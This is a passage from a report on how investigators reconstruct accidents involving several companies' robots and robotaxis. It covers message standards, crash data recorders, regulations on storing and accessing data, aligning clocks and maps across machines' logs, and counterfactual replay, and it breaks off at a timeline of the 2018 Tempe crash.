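| VDA 5050 | Robots report their state after each relevant event and at least every 30 seconds | UTC, to the millisecond | Manufacturer and serial number; security is out of scope | Assigns none to operators, integrators or manufacturers |
| SAE J2735 | Outside its stated scope | Milliseconds within the minute | Temporary number, with a separate signing certificate | Outside its stated scope |
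| ASTM F3548 | Requires logging, partly to inform later fairness rules | Internet time format; cites the usual protocol for synchronising clocks | Each flight has one responsible traffic service | Regulator sets priorities; flight crews must obey airspace restrictions |
| ENSEMBLE | Suggests logging encryption keys during tests | One timestamp for measurements of different ages | Signing certificates, which would change during real journeys | Driver is responsible for the driving |

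None of the entries in the last column is a rule for deciding fault after an accident. ENSEMBLE's comes closest, since it makes the driver responsible for the driving, but it doesn't settle who is at fault if the driver did everything right and a message was lost.

The entries under "Time" mostly cover how to format timestamps, and a timestamp written to the millisecond can still come from a less accurate clock. For drone traffic services, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* adds that providers should stamp all logged data in UTC and keep it in an exportable form. Using UTC would at least save investigators from working out which time zone each company used.

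In VDA's message numbering, the sender increases the number by one for each message, whether or not the message arrives. If a controller's log jumps from message 512 to 514, the controller probably missed message 513.

### What a signed message can prove

Suppose Company A's delivery robot had been broadcasting signed messages, and investigators found one in the memory of Company B's robotaxi. The message is stamped 14:02:07.700 and reports that the robot is reversing at 0.5 metres per second. According to the robotaxi's log, the swerve began at 14:02:08.100.

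If the signature is valid, someone with the robot's secret key signed exactly those contents. Company B can't have invented or altered the message, and Company A would struggle to argue that its robot had reported standing still. Since the message was in the robotaxi's memory, the car presumably received it. Nobody could establish this much from two private logs that the companies wrote themselves.

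But the robotaxi may not have used the message. The radio may have stored it without passing it to the software that plans the car's path, or the software may have discarded it because the message conflicted with the camera data. Only Company B's internal records could show which happened.

A valid signature also does not guarantee that a message is accurate, because a faulty sensor's reading gets the same signature as a correct one. Position errors are a particular problem. ENSEMBLE required trucks to know their position to within 1 metre, which is fine on a motorway, but a robot that is wrong by a metre can report that it is on the pavement when it is in the road.

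The time in the message comes from the robot's own clock. If that clock was half a second slow, the robot actually reported its reversal at 14:02:08.200, a tenth of a second after the robotaxi began to swerve, so this message can't have caused the swerve. Company A also holds the key, so in principle it could sign a message after the accident with an earlier time on it. A message that survives only in Company A's files is therefore much weaker evidence than the same message in someone else's files.

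Signing messages also takes computing power, which gives engineers a reason to do less of it. When ENSEMBLE simulated heavy use, with a platoon of eight trucks running two manufacturers' communication systems, the trucks had trouble keeping up 20 messages a second. The project suggested that encryption alone was probably enough for security, and that trucks might sign less often or not at all. That may be enough to keep outsiders away, but it would weaken the messages as evidence because every truck in the platoon shares the same group key. Encryption would show that a message came from some member of the platoon, but not which one.

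### Whether conformity shows due care

Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a vendor whose machine conforms to a standard has a decent argument that it did. Engineers from rival companies worked out the standard together. The vendor can't test every update against every competitor's machine, so conforming to the standard may be the most that anyone can reasonably expect. L3Harris defended its boat software in a similar way after the June 2025 towing accident.

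Companies also seek official recognition for standards. The drone industry association GUTMA reviewed F3548 against EU rules through a task force led by two companies, ANRA Technologies and Alphabet's Wing. It concluded that the standard meets the EU's interoperability requirements for several services, and ASTM accepted its recommendations, as Unmanned Airspace reported. According to ASTM, EU guidance names F3548 as a possible means of compliance. This helps a company get permission to operate. It is much less clear that it helps the company against a claim by an injured person, who took no part in the process and is asking who is responsible for the injury.

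Critics answer that two machines can each meet a standard and still be dangerous together. The trucks that applied one rule in two different ways are a mild, real example, and the two warehouse robots in one aisle are a worse, hypothetical one. Kroll and colleagues make the same objection to testing components separately, and it still applies when both companies use the same standard.

The publishers mostly agree with the critics here. VDA warns that its document "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard" and that using it relieves nobody of responsibility for their own actions. ASTM says F3548 addresses one part of the case for safety in the air. Publishers write disclaimers to protect themselves, so these statements shouldn't carry too much weight, but they make it harder for a vendor to present conformity as proof that its machine was safe.

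Courts have also been unwilling to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, which would have received storm warnings, even though most tugs had no radio. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

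How much conformity to a standard counts in a company's favor probably depends on what went wrong. If a receiver misread a speed because it assumed the wrong units, the sender's conformity to the format comes close to clearing it of blame. If two cars both pulled out, knowing that each sent correct J2735 messages does very little to establish whether either should have gone. It also matters how conformity was checked. An automated test report for F3548 software from InterUSS, an open-source drone traffic project, marks some checks as "pass" and others as "not tested", so a general statement that a product conforms could cover different amounts of testing.

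Failing to conform to a standard may be stronger evidence in a liability claim than conforming to it. If coordinating flight plans in advance makes mid-air collisions a hundred times less likely, an operator that chose not to take part will need a good reason for that choice. The claimant would still have to show that taking part would have prevented the collision in question.

### The robot and the robotaxi

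Company A's delivery robot and Company B's robotaxi share no standard, so neither company can cite compliance as a defense, and the cyclist can't claim that either one breached a common rule. The case rests on ordinary traffic law and the general duty to take care. Investigators won't find a signed message in either machine's memory, so they will have to use the robotaxi's own sensors and software to establish what information it had about the robot.

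Without changes, none of the four standards would fit the encounter. VDA 5050 needs a controller that both companies obey, and a public street has none. F3548 separates journeys planned in advance, but the robot probably decided to back off the kerb only a moment before it moved. Each vehicle must agree to join an ENSEMBLE platoon.

J2735 comes closest, because machines with no prior connection can use it. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2022) extended it beyond cars by adding a personal safety message for people such as pedestrians and cyclists. If the robot had broadcast its movements ten times a second, the robotaxi could have been notified of the reversal within about a tenth of a second. That might still have been too late, because a car like the one in the earlier braking example needs 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A message sent as the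 robot began to move would have helped only if the robotaxi was further away than that.

A message sent one second before the robot moved would have given the robotaxi another 10 metres. The robot would have had to broadcast what it was about to do as well as what it was doing. This is technically possible, since VDA already requires warehouse robots that plan their own paths to share those paths and estimated arrival times with the controller. On the street, the robotaxi would also need a rule for responding to the warning. If Company B's software had been free to ignore the warning, the cyclist might still have been hit, but there would be much better evidence of what warning Company B's car had received.

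## What each machine records and who can obtain it

Company A's delivery robot and Company B's robotaxi exchanged no messages, so the electronic evidence about the cyclist's injury is limited to what each machine recorded. A robotaxi company probably keeps much more detailed logs than any regulator requires, because its engineers use them to improve the software. But the company chooses what these extra logs contain and how long to keep them, so an injured person can rely only on the records that the law requires.

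The two most important recorders are the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). An EDR saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. A DSSAD also saves what an automated driving system did and detected.

### Event data recorders

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes how an EDR works:

1. While the car is moving, the EDR writes readings into a temporary buffer that holds only the last few seconds. New readings replace the oldest ones.
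2. A crash passes a set threshold of severity. This is the trigger.
3. The EDR copies the buffer into permanent memory, along with readings from the crash itself. A capacitor supplies the power, because the crash may have cut off the battery.

If nothing triggers the EDR, the readings are gone within seconds.

Under the US rule on event data recorders (EDRs), 49 CFR Part 563, a recorder is triggered when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds or when an airbag deploys.

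The US rule on event data recorders (EDRs), 49 CFR Part 563, sets what an EDR must record if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. It applies only to light vehicles that must have front airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed making EDRs compulsory in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every manufacturer already fitted them. The agency estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have an EDR that complies with Part 563. A driverless van built only for parcels has no seats and needs no airbags, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it. The EU has required an EDR in every new car since July 2024.

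Part 563 originally required 5 seconds of pre-crash data, at 2 samples a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at 10 samples a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech had found that 5-second recordings missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. They estimated that 20 seconds would cover what the driver did before the crash in 90% of cases.

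The higher sampling rate may be just as useful in a joint accident. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres between samples at the old rate and 1 metre at the new one. At the old rate, if the robotaxi braked and then swerved 0.3 seconds later, both could first appear in the same sample, and investigators couldn't tell which came first.

The new requirement will take years to reach all new cars. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (May 2026) replaced the original deadline of September 2027 with a gradual schedule. The requirement will apply to 25% of the EDR-equipped vehicles that a manufacturer builds in the year from September 2028, 50% the next year, 75% the year after, and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

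Manufacturers and suppliers supported the delay, arguing that longer recordings need more memory and larger capacitors, which could mean redesigning the parts around them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that the 2027 deadline might have led some companies to disable their EDRs, which Part 563 would have allowed. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that longer recordings needed only minor software updates and a little more memory. NHTSA largely accepted the industry's case and estimated that the delay would save companies between $36 million and $90 million.

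### Crashes that an EDR misses

The trigger in Part 563 works well for a crash between two cars, but badly when a robotaxi hits something much lighter or causes a crash without hitting anything.

When the Waymo robotaxi hit the Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood, it was travelling at 4 mph (6.4 km/h). A car's speed must change by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds to trigger an EDR, so the impact would have been too weak even if it had stopped the car completely. The car had braked hard just before, but braking doesn't trigger an EDR either. The hardest braking on a dry road, about 9 metres per second squared, changes a car's speed by only about 5 km/h in that time.

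A crash can also seriously injure someone without reaching the threshold, so the EDR might save nothing. Suppose Company B's 2,200 kg robotaxi hits the cyclist at 40 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. If the car, cyclist and bicycle move together after the impact, the car slows by 40 × 90/2,290, or about 1.6 km/h. By the same calculation, the car would have to be travelling at more than 200 km/h to reach the threshold.

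The UN's rule on EDRs partly deals with this by also requiring an EDR to save its data if the car sets off a device that protects pedestrians and cyclists, such as a bonnet that pops up to cushion the impact. But not every car has such a device. The rule also excludes the location, date and time of the crash from the recording, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Without a date or time, investigators need other evidence to match an EDR recording to a second machine's log.

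Even a complete EDR recording would leave out much of what investigators need. Part 563 requires speed, throttle and brake readings from before a crash, but steering is optional, so the recording might not include the robotaxi's swerve. It also wouldn't show what the driving software had detected. Investigators could ask a human driver what they saw. SAE International's recommended practice, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), notes that without a human driver, the automated driving system could be the only source of an account of the crash. The practice sets a common format for the data such a logger saves, but following it is voluntary.

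### Data storage systems for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which require each one to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two parallel sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation is for a wider group that includes the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

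Neither set of rules automatically binds companies yet. According to the United Nations (2026) notice, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted under its treaty unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect only where a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decide not to, as long as it gives its reasons in writing.

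A DSSAD records two kinds of data, according to the summary in *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The first is a timestamped list of events, such as the system switching on or off, leaving the conditions it can handle, or starting a fallback manoeuvre. The second is a continuous recording around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor data. The British transport research company TRL, in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, adds that a log of the system's braking, lights and signals can help show how it interacted with other road users.

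The draft also requires camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, under an April 2026 correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At 10 metres per second, the robotaxi travels 70 metres in the 7 seconds before the trigger. The images would probably show the delivery robot reaching the kerb and backing off it.

The required resolution for those images was still under debate in June 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026). A low-resolution image might show a robot in the road but not whether it was moving. Images also don't show what the software predicted. A record that the robotaxi had detected the robot would rule out a detection failure, but investigators would still need to know whether the software expected the robot to keep going.

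The company can store DSSAD data in the vehicle or elsewhere, such as on its own servers. Either way, the data must be retrievable through an interface that meets a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Storing the data elsewhere protects it if the car burns, but leaves it under the control of a company with an interest in the outcome.

An earlier UN rule, on automated lane keeping, gives some idea of how long such records last. It treats 2,500 timed entries as about six months' use, after which new entries replace the oldest. It also allows the recorded times to be wrong by up to a second. That precision is enough to show whether a human or the software was driving, but not whether the robot moved before the robotaxi swerved. Investigators would also have to align the records from the two machines.

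### The dispute over how much to save

CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomed the UN rules but objected to the amount of data to be retained. Its *Shaping the standard* (2026) warns that requiring "excessive or non-essential data retention" would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

A rough calculation suggests that storage costs alone are a weak objection, at least for robotaxis. Suppose six cameras each save ten 200-kilobyte images a second. A 14-second recording is then 840 images, or 168 megabytes. If every car in a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's, made one recording a day, the company would collect about 245 terabytes in a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping that year's recordings would cost about $5,000 a month. The objection is stronger for millions of private cars, and for memory inside the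 vehicle that has to survive a crash.

The bigger disagreement is about what should trigger a recording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to another object divided by the closing speed. Associations of carmakers and suppliers had submitted a position paper on the idea a few days earlier, according to the list of documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By March 2026 the working group had moved near misses to a second phase. According to the group's notes on GlobalAutoRegs, members still needed to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety.

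For joint harm, the trigger for saving data is probably the most important thing the UN left undecided. Suppose Company B's robotaxi brakes suddenly for no good reason, and a rival's robotaxi swerves around it and hits a cyclist. The first car's DSSAD might contain a timestamped entry if the system started a fallback manoeuvre. But because that car did not collide with anything, a collision trigger would not save the images or sensor data that could explain the braking. A time-to-collision trigger would probably save them if it also covered vehicles approaching from behind.

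Sudden braking could itself trigger a recording. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that in trucks and buses sudden braking is an unreliable sign of a crash, and too sensitive a trigger if companies have to keep the recordings for several months. The associations prefer to start a recording when a collision is detected. Their concern about false alarms is reasonable, but a collision trigger would miss a vehicle that provoked the crash without colliding with anything.

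The UN's telecommunications agency has already published a specification for detecting and recording near misses so that people can investigate them later (ITU, 2022).

### China and California

China moved earlier than the UN. Its compulsory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets requirements for what the system records, how people read the data, and how the system resists tampering and survives a crash. In February 2026, the UN working group had still not agreed whether data storage should be fire-resistant.

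The UN and Chinese rules may stay different. The UN rules rely heavily on manufacturers to make and document their own case that a vehicle is safe. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country's wider regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company selling the same robotaxi in China and in countries that apply the UN rules may therefore have to meet two sets of recording requirements.

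The US has no federal requirement for a DSSAD, though the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, argues in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that its investigations show the need for one. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous vehicle to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision with another vehicle, a person or an object, and requires the company to keep the data for three years. The rule has no minimum speed, so it covers even a 4 mph collision.

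The table compares what these rules would require a robotaxi to save in three situations.

| | Hits a cyclist | Bumps a delivery robot at 4 mph | Provokes a crash without touching anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US EDR (Part 563)** | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **UN DSSAD** | Timed events, sensor data and 14 seconds of images, if it detects the collision | The same, if it detects the collision | At most, timed events |
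| **California vehicle code** | 30 seconds of sensor data | 30 seconds of sensor data | Nothing |

### Robots, drones and warehouse vehicles

None of those rules covers Company A's delivery robot. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, vans, trucks, buses and some very light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. American states that allow delivery robots on pavements typically limit their weight and speed, and require brakes, a label naming the operator and often insurance, but they don't typically require a data recorder. The robot's reversal started the accident, but whether any record of it exists may depend entirely on Company A.

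The US Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position, height and speed about once a second, but it doesn't require them to keep a copy. Anyone nearby with a receiver can save the broadcasts. A pilot must report an accident to the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if it seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. The report is the pilot's own account, so it may contain little of what the software recorded.

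In a warehouse, the best record is probably the fleet controller's log, which can include the regular state reports that VDA 5050 requires from each robot. US employers must tell the workplace safety regulator within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital after an accident, but this duty does not cover the robot's data.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as warehouse vehicles and probably delivery robots. If software performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve after sale, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. This requirement may not apply to robots with fixed software. The data is closer to what investigators need than an EDR's because it concerns why the machine acted. But the requirement exists so that authorities can check that a machine complies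 with the regulation, and it gives people injured by the machine no right to obtain the data.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the date and time, the robot's sensor readings, its motor commands and the state of its control software. They called it "ethical" because they thought nobody could properly establish why a robot had hurt someone, or hold anyone accountable, without such a record.

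Continuous recording would solve the trigger problem. In the running example, Company A's robot touched nothing, so no collision sensor would have gone off, but a black box would still contain the moments before the robot reversed. A record of a child stepping in front of the robot would give Company A a good defence, while a record of its software detecting a false obstacle, as Skynet's did in 2007, would give the cyclist a much better claim.

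The comparison with aviation is somewhat too favourable, though. Flight recorders are useful partly because independent investigators have the legal power to collect and read them, and Winfield and Jirotka accepted that robots would need an investigation process too. There are also far more robots than airliners, and they film people on the pavement all day. A black box that overwrites its data after a few hours would be better for privacy, but Company A would have to find out about the accident before the data was lost. Even with a record of every number a neural network calculated, engineers might struggle to establish why the machine reversed.

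### What US crash reports show

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. These reports are the main source of public information about robotaxi crashes in the US. Since a revision in June 2025, a company has had five days to report the more serious crashes, including any in which its vehicle hits a cyclist or pedestrian. It reports less serious crashes monthly, and only if they probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, so the bump in West Hollywood might not have to be reported today.

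The order's definition of a crash suits joint harm better than an EDR's trigger does. A company must report a crash if its vehicle contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle hitting something, even if its own vehicle touched nothing. So if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and makes another company's car swerve into a cyclist, the robotaxi's company would have to report the crash. In practice, it can do so only if it learns that the crash happened and that someone blames its car.

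Each company files its own report, so NHTSA gets at least two if two rival robotaxis collide, and may get more if different companies make and operate the same car. A company can also update its report later. As *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) explains, the published file therefore lists reports rather than crashes. The paper's analysis of crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 uses only the latest version of each report, groups reports with the same incident number, and checks for duplicates by comparing details such as timing, vehicle movements and injuries.

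The West Hollywood crash involved two companies, but the report NHTSA published came from Waymo. Delivery robots that travel mainly on pavements are probably not motor vehicles under US law, so their companies do not have to report under the order. In the running example, Company B would have to tell NHTSA that its robotaxi had hit a cyclist, but Company A would not have to report that its robot had backed into the road.

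Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The description matters most in joint accidents. On Waymo's form for the West Hollywood crash, only the description mentioned a delivery robot. If NHTSA had withheld it at Waymo's request, the public report would have shown little more than that a robotaxi hit something at 4 mph.

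There is pressure both to expand the reports and to cut them back. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants them to state whether the car was outside its design conditions, whether a system failed and whether anyone was assisting the car remotely. It also wants companies to report how many miles they drive, since crash counts mean little without mileage. Information about remote assistance would have been useful in West Hollywood, where Serve said that a supervisor had control of its robot, but only if delivery robot companies had also been required to report.

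The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), commenting on the UN rules, worries about having to report the same crash under several systems. It also argues that some of the UN's thresholds measure severity poorly, because a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car needing a tow. That seems right, but the towing threshold could still be useful for joint harm, where a minor knock may be the only sign that two companies' machines misread each other. NHTSA has moved towards lighter reporting. In 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with requirements it described as streamlined.

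### Who owns the data and who can get it

In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 says that EDR data belongs to the vehicle's owner or the person leasing it. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and anonymous research. Congress wanted to stop insurers and others from reading drivers' data without asking. But a company usually owns a robotaxi, so the law gives Company B control over evidence about its own car.

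The act also covers only EDR data. Most of the useful evidence about a robotaxi is in the company's own logs, which it can treat as confidential business records. A technical group within the engineering association IEEE has proposed locking EDR and DSSAD data with digital keys, so that outsiders couldn't delete or copy it through the car's diagnostic port. The owner and anyone with a legal right to the data would hold keys. This would protect the data well against thieves, but it wouldn't help the cyclist unless the law gave injured people a right to the data too.

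The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data it generates. An operator that bought delivery robots from another company could demand their data from that company and pass it on to investigators. However, the "user" is whoever owns or rents the machine, which again leaves out the cyclist. The act also doesn't generally cover information that a company derives by further processing the data, so the robotaxi's prediction of where the robot would go might fall outside it. The cyclist could separately use data protection law to ask for camera images of themselves.

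An injured person usually has to get these records through the courts. In the US, a person who sues can demand relevant records, including software logs, from the other side before trial, although companies often dispute how much they must hand over and insist on keeping it confidential. The person suing can also demand records from a company that isn't part of the lawsuit. Courts in the EU can order disclosure under newer rules on product liability.

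A court order is no use if the records no longer exist. In US federal courts, a company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise one that lets data disappear after that. Company B would know within seconds that its robotaxi had hit someone, but Company A might not know that anything had happened. Its robot touched nothing and may have carried on with its delivery while new data overwrote the only record of why it backed into the road.

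## Combining several companies' records into one account

Even if investigators reach Company A before its delivery robot overwrites its data, and Company B hands over its robotaxi's logs, the investigators still have two separate accounts of the accident. The machines used different clocks and maps, and each log lists the other machine only as a numbered object. Investigators have to resolve these differences in order, starting with the clocks, because an error in matching the clocks carries into every later step.

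### Preserving the data and the software

Investigators should copy both machines' logs before anyone switches the machines back on, because a restart can overwrite memory or install an update. For each copy, they also calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every digit in the file. If someone later alters a single reading, the file's hash will no longer match the original. Investigators should collect footage from shops and passing cars just as urgently, because many cameras record over it within days.

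Investigators also need, as evidence, the exact software version each machine was running, along with its map, settings and sensor calibration. That version can disappear quickly. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's driving software after 16 crashes in Texas. The agency received notice of a recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, and Avride was to update all of them by the end of the month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Companies should replace unsafe software quickly, but once every car has the new version, nobody can test the old one unless the company has kept a copy.

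### Fixing the clocks

In the running example, suppose the two logs contain these times:

- **Company A:** the robot starts to reverse at 14:02:07.700, and its back wheels drop off the kerb into the road at 14:02:08.200.
- **Company B:** the robotaxi starts to swerve at 14:02:08.100 and hits the cyclist at 14:02:09.000.

If both clocks agree, the robotaxi swerved a tenth of a second before the robot was in the road, so Company A could argue that the car swerved to avoid a robot that was still on the kerb.

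But if the robot's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the robotaxi's, the wheels dropped at 14:02:08.000 by the robotaxi's clock. That is a tenth of a second before the swerve, so the robot moved into the road first.

The same 0.2-second error also misplaces the robotaxi, which travels 2 metres in that time at 10 metres per second. If the robotaxi was really 14 metres away when the robot started to reverse, the uncorrected logs would put it only 12 metres away. That would also help Company B, which wants to show that its car had little room to stop.

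To find the difference between the clocks, investigators need an event that appears in both records. A collision between the two machines is ideal because both machines' motion sensors register the jolt at the same instant. Engineers could have aligned the logs from the West Hollywood collision this way.

Company A's robot and Company B's robotaxi never touched, but video can link their records. Suppose a shop camera filmed the accident at 30 frames a second. The robot's wheels drop in frame 300, and the car hits the cyclist one second later, in frame 330. Company B's log puts the impact at 14:02:09.000, so the wheels dropped at 14:02:08.000 by the robotaxi's clock. Company A's log records the drop at 14:02:08.200, so the robot's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the robotaxi's.

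Each event could have happened at any point between two frames, so the one-second interval could be wrong by about 0.03 seconds. That error is small enough to establish that the wheels dropped before the swerve. At five frames a second, the error could be 0.2 seconds, which would leave the order in doubt. Cheap cameras also skip frames, so investigators should check the frame rate against something with a known timing, such as a traffic light.

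The robotaxi's own cameras could do the same job, perhaps better, since they probably share a clock with the rest of the car. The shop's footage is still a useful check because neither company controls it.

A single clock correction is enough for an accident that lasts a few seconds. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 0.0002 seconds in ten seconds, but 0.07 seconds in an hour. An event from the accident itself would therefore be a better reference for the correction than one from earlier in the robot's shift.

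### Putting positions on one map

Robotaxis often work out where they are by comparing what their sensors detect with a map their company made. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 used GPS to find its position when its driving system switched on, then relied mainly on laser measurements and Uber's map, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Two companies' maps can put the same kerb in slightly different places.

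Investigators can align the two machines' maps using fixed landmarks that both machines detected, such as a lamp post and the corner of a building. Two landmarks are enough to work out how far one map has shifted and turned relative to the other, and a third provides a check. Even a one-degree error in rotation moves a point 20 metres away by 35 centimetres. Surveying the street and fitting both maps to the survey is better still, because neither company's map then becomes the standard.

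Suppose Company A's log puts the back of the robot 0.1 metres into the road when the robotaxi reached it. The survey shows that everything on Company A's map is 0.4 metres too far from the road, so the robot was really 0.5 metres in. In a lane 3 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide has 0.5 metres to spare on each side. It could have driven past a robot that stuck out by 0.1 metres, but not safely past one that stuck out by 0.5 metres and was still reversing. The correction therefore affects whether the robotaxi needed to leave its lane.

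Investigators also have to check which part of a machine each recorded position refers to. If a car's log gives the position of the middle of its rear axle, the front bumper may be nearly 4 metres further forward.

### Matching detections to real paths

The robotaxi's log records Company A's robot as an unnamed object, perhaps "object 31" with a position, a speed, a label and a predicted path. After aligning the two machines' clocks and maps, investigators can lay object 31's track over the path that the robot's own wheel sensors recorded.

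Suppose the robot started to reverse at 14:02:07.500 by the robotaxi's clock, but object 31's speed stayed at zero until 14:02:07.800. The robotaxi had detected the robot, but took 0.3 seconds to register that it was moving. If the predicted path still led onto the pavement after that, the software had also failed to use what it had detected, which is a separate fault. Company B's log alone might not reveal the delay, because only the robot's record shows when the robot started moving.

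Matching objects across companies' records can be awkward because software sometimes records one object as two, or loses track of an object and gives it a new number when it reappears. Investigators then have to use position to work out which entries belong to the same object.

They should also check the robot's object list for the car. If the car is missing, the robot may have had a blind spot. If the list shows the car 14 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, and the robot reversed anyway, Company A has much more to explain. Fletcher and colleagues likewise used both cars' logs to explain the 2007 collision between Talos and Skynet.

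The result is a single timeline:

| Robotaxi's clock | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.500 | Robot starts to reverse, with the robotaxi 14 metres away | Company A's log, corrected by 0.2 seconds; Company B's position log |
| 14:02:07.800 | Robotaxi's software registers that the robot is moving | Company B's object list |
| 14:02:08.000 | Robot's back wheels drop into the road | Company A's log, corrected; shop camera |
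| 14:02:08.100 | Robotaxi starts to swerve, 8 metres from the robot | Company B's log |
| 14:02:09.000 | Robotaxi hits the cyclist | Company B's log; shop camera |

The last column matters because some entries depend on one company's records alone. For example, only Company B's records support the times of 14:02:07.800 and 14:02:08.100, although the shop camera might roughly confirm the swerve.

### Testing the account by counterfactual replay

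A timeline shows what happened, but not what would have happened if one machine had behaved differently. Counterfactual replay tests this by simulating the same event with one machine's behaviour changed. For the running example, investigators might run four simulations, assuming that the robotaxi can brake at 5 metres per second squared:

1. **Nothing changes.** The simulated robotaxi should swerve at about 14:02:08.100. If it doesn't, the simulation is missing something and the other results aren't worth much.
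2. **The robot stays on the kerb.** The robotaxi drives past and the cyclist is unhurt.
3. **The robotaxi approaches at 7 metres per second.** It takes 0.6 seconds to react, as it did in the accident, and stops after about 9 metres, 5 metres short of the robot. The cyclist is unhurt.
4. **The robotaxi brakes in its lane instead of swerving.** It hits the robot at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 metres per second (10 mph). The robot may be wrecked, but the cyclist is unhurt.

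The second and third simulations support the claim that both machines were necessary to the injury. The fourth is unfavorable to Company B because it suggests that without the swerve, a robot would have been damaged but no person would have been injured. The legal significance of these results depends on the tests of causation that apply.

The third simulation has a weakness: the robot follows its recorded path, so it can't react to the car's slower speed. If the robot's software had taken that speed into account, the robot might have reversed at a different moment or not at all. To find out, investigators would have to run both companies' software together and let each respond to the other. They should repeat the run many times, because small differences in timing inside a computer can change the outcome.

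A replay needs the version of each vendor's software that was running at the time of the accident, because small details can change the result. The 2007 collision depended partly on Talos's speed threshold for moving objects. A simulation using a generic driving program, or a later version of Talos's software with a lower threshold, might have shown no collision.

### When a vendor refuses or has updated its software

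If the vendor has updated its software but kept the old version, investigators can check that they have the right one by feeding it the sensor data from the accident and comparing its decisions with those in the original log. If it doesn't register the robot's movement at about 14:02:07.800, something differs from the original run. This check also makes it harder for a company to supply a better version than the one running during the accident.

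A vendor that won't hand over its software may agree to run the replay itself. This can work if the investigators choose the inputs, watch the run and keep the results, so that the vendor can't run 50 simulations in private and publish the one that favors it most.

If the vendor refuses completely, an investigator with legal powers may be able to compel it. Otherwise, investigators can try a range of assumptions and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Suppose nobody outside Company B knows how quickly its car can react, but anything from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds is plausible. From 10 metres per second, the car needs between 13 and 17 metres to stop. It had 14 metres, so investigators can't tell whether prompt braking would have stopped it in time. From 7 metres per second, it needs at most 9.8 metres. Investigators can conclude that approaching at that speed would have prevented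 the accident, without access to Company B's software.

Testing only the new version may show that the company has fixed the fault, but not what the old software would have done in other circumstances.

### Tempe, 2018: Uber's software in Volvo's car

The Tempe crash involved one car with technology from two companies. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise.

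The NTSB built its timeline from the data that Uber's system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
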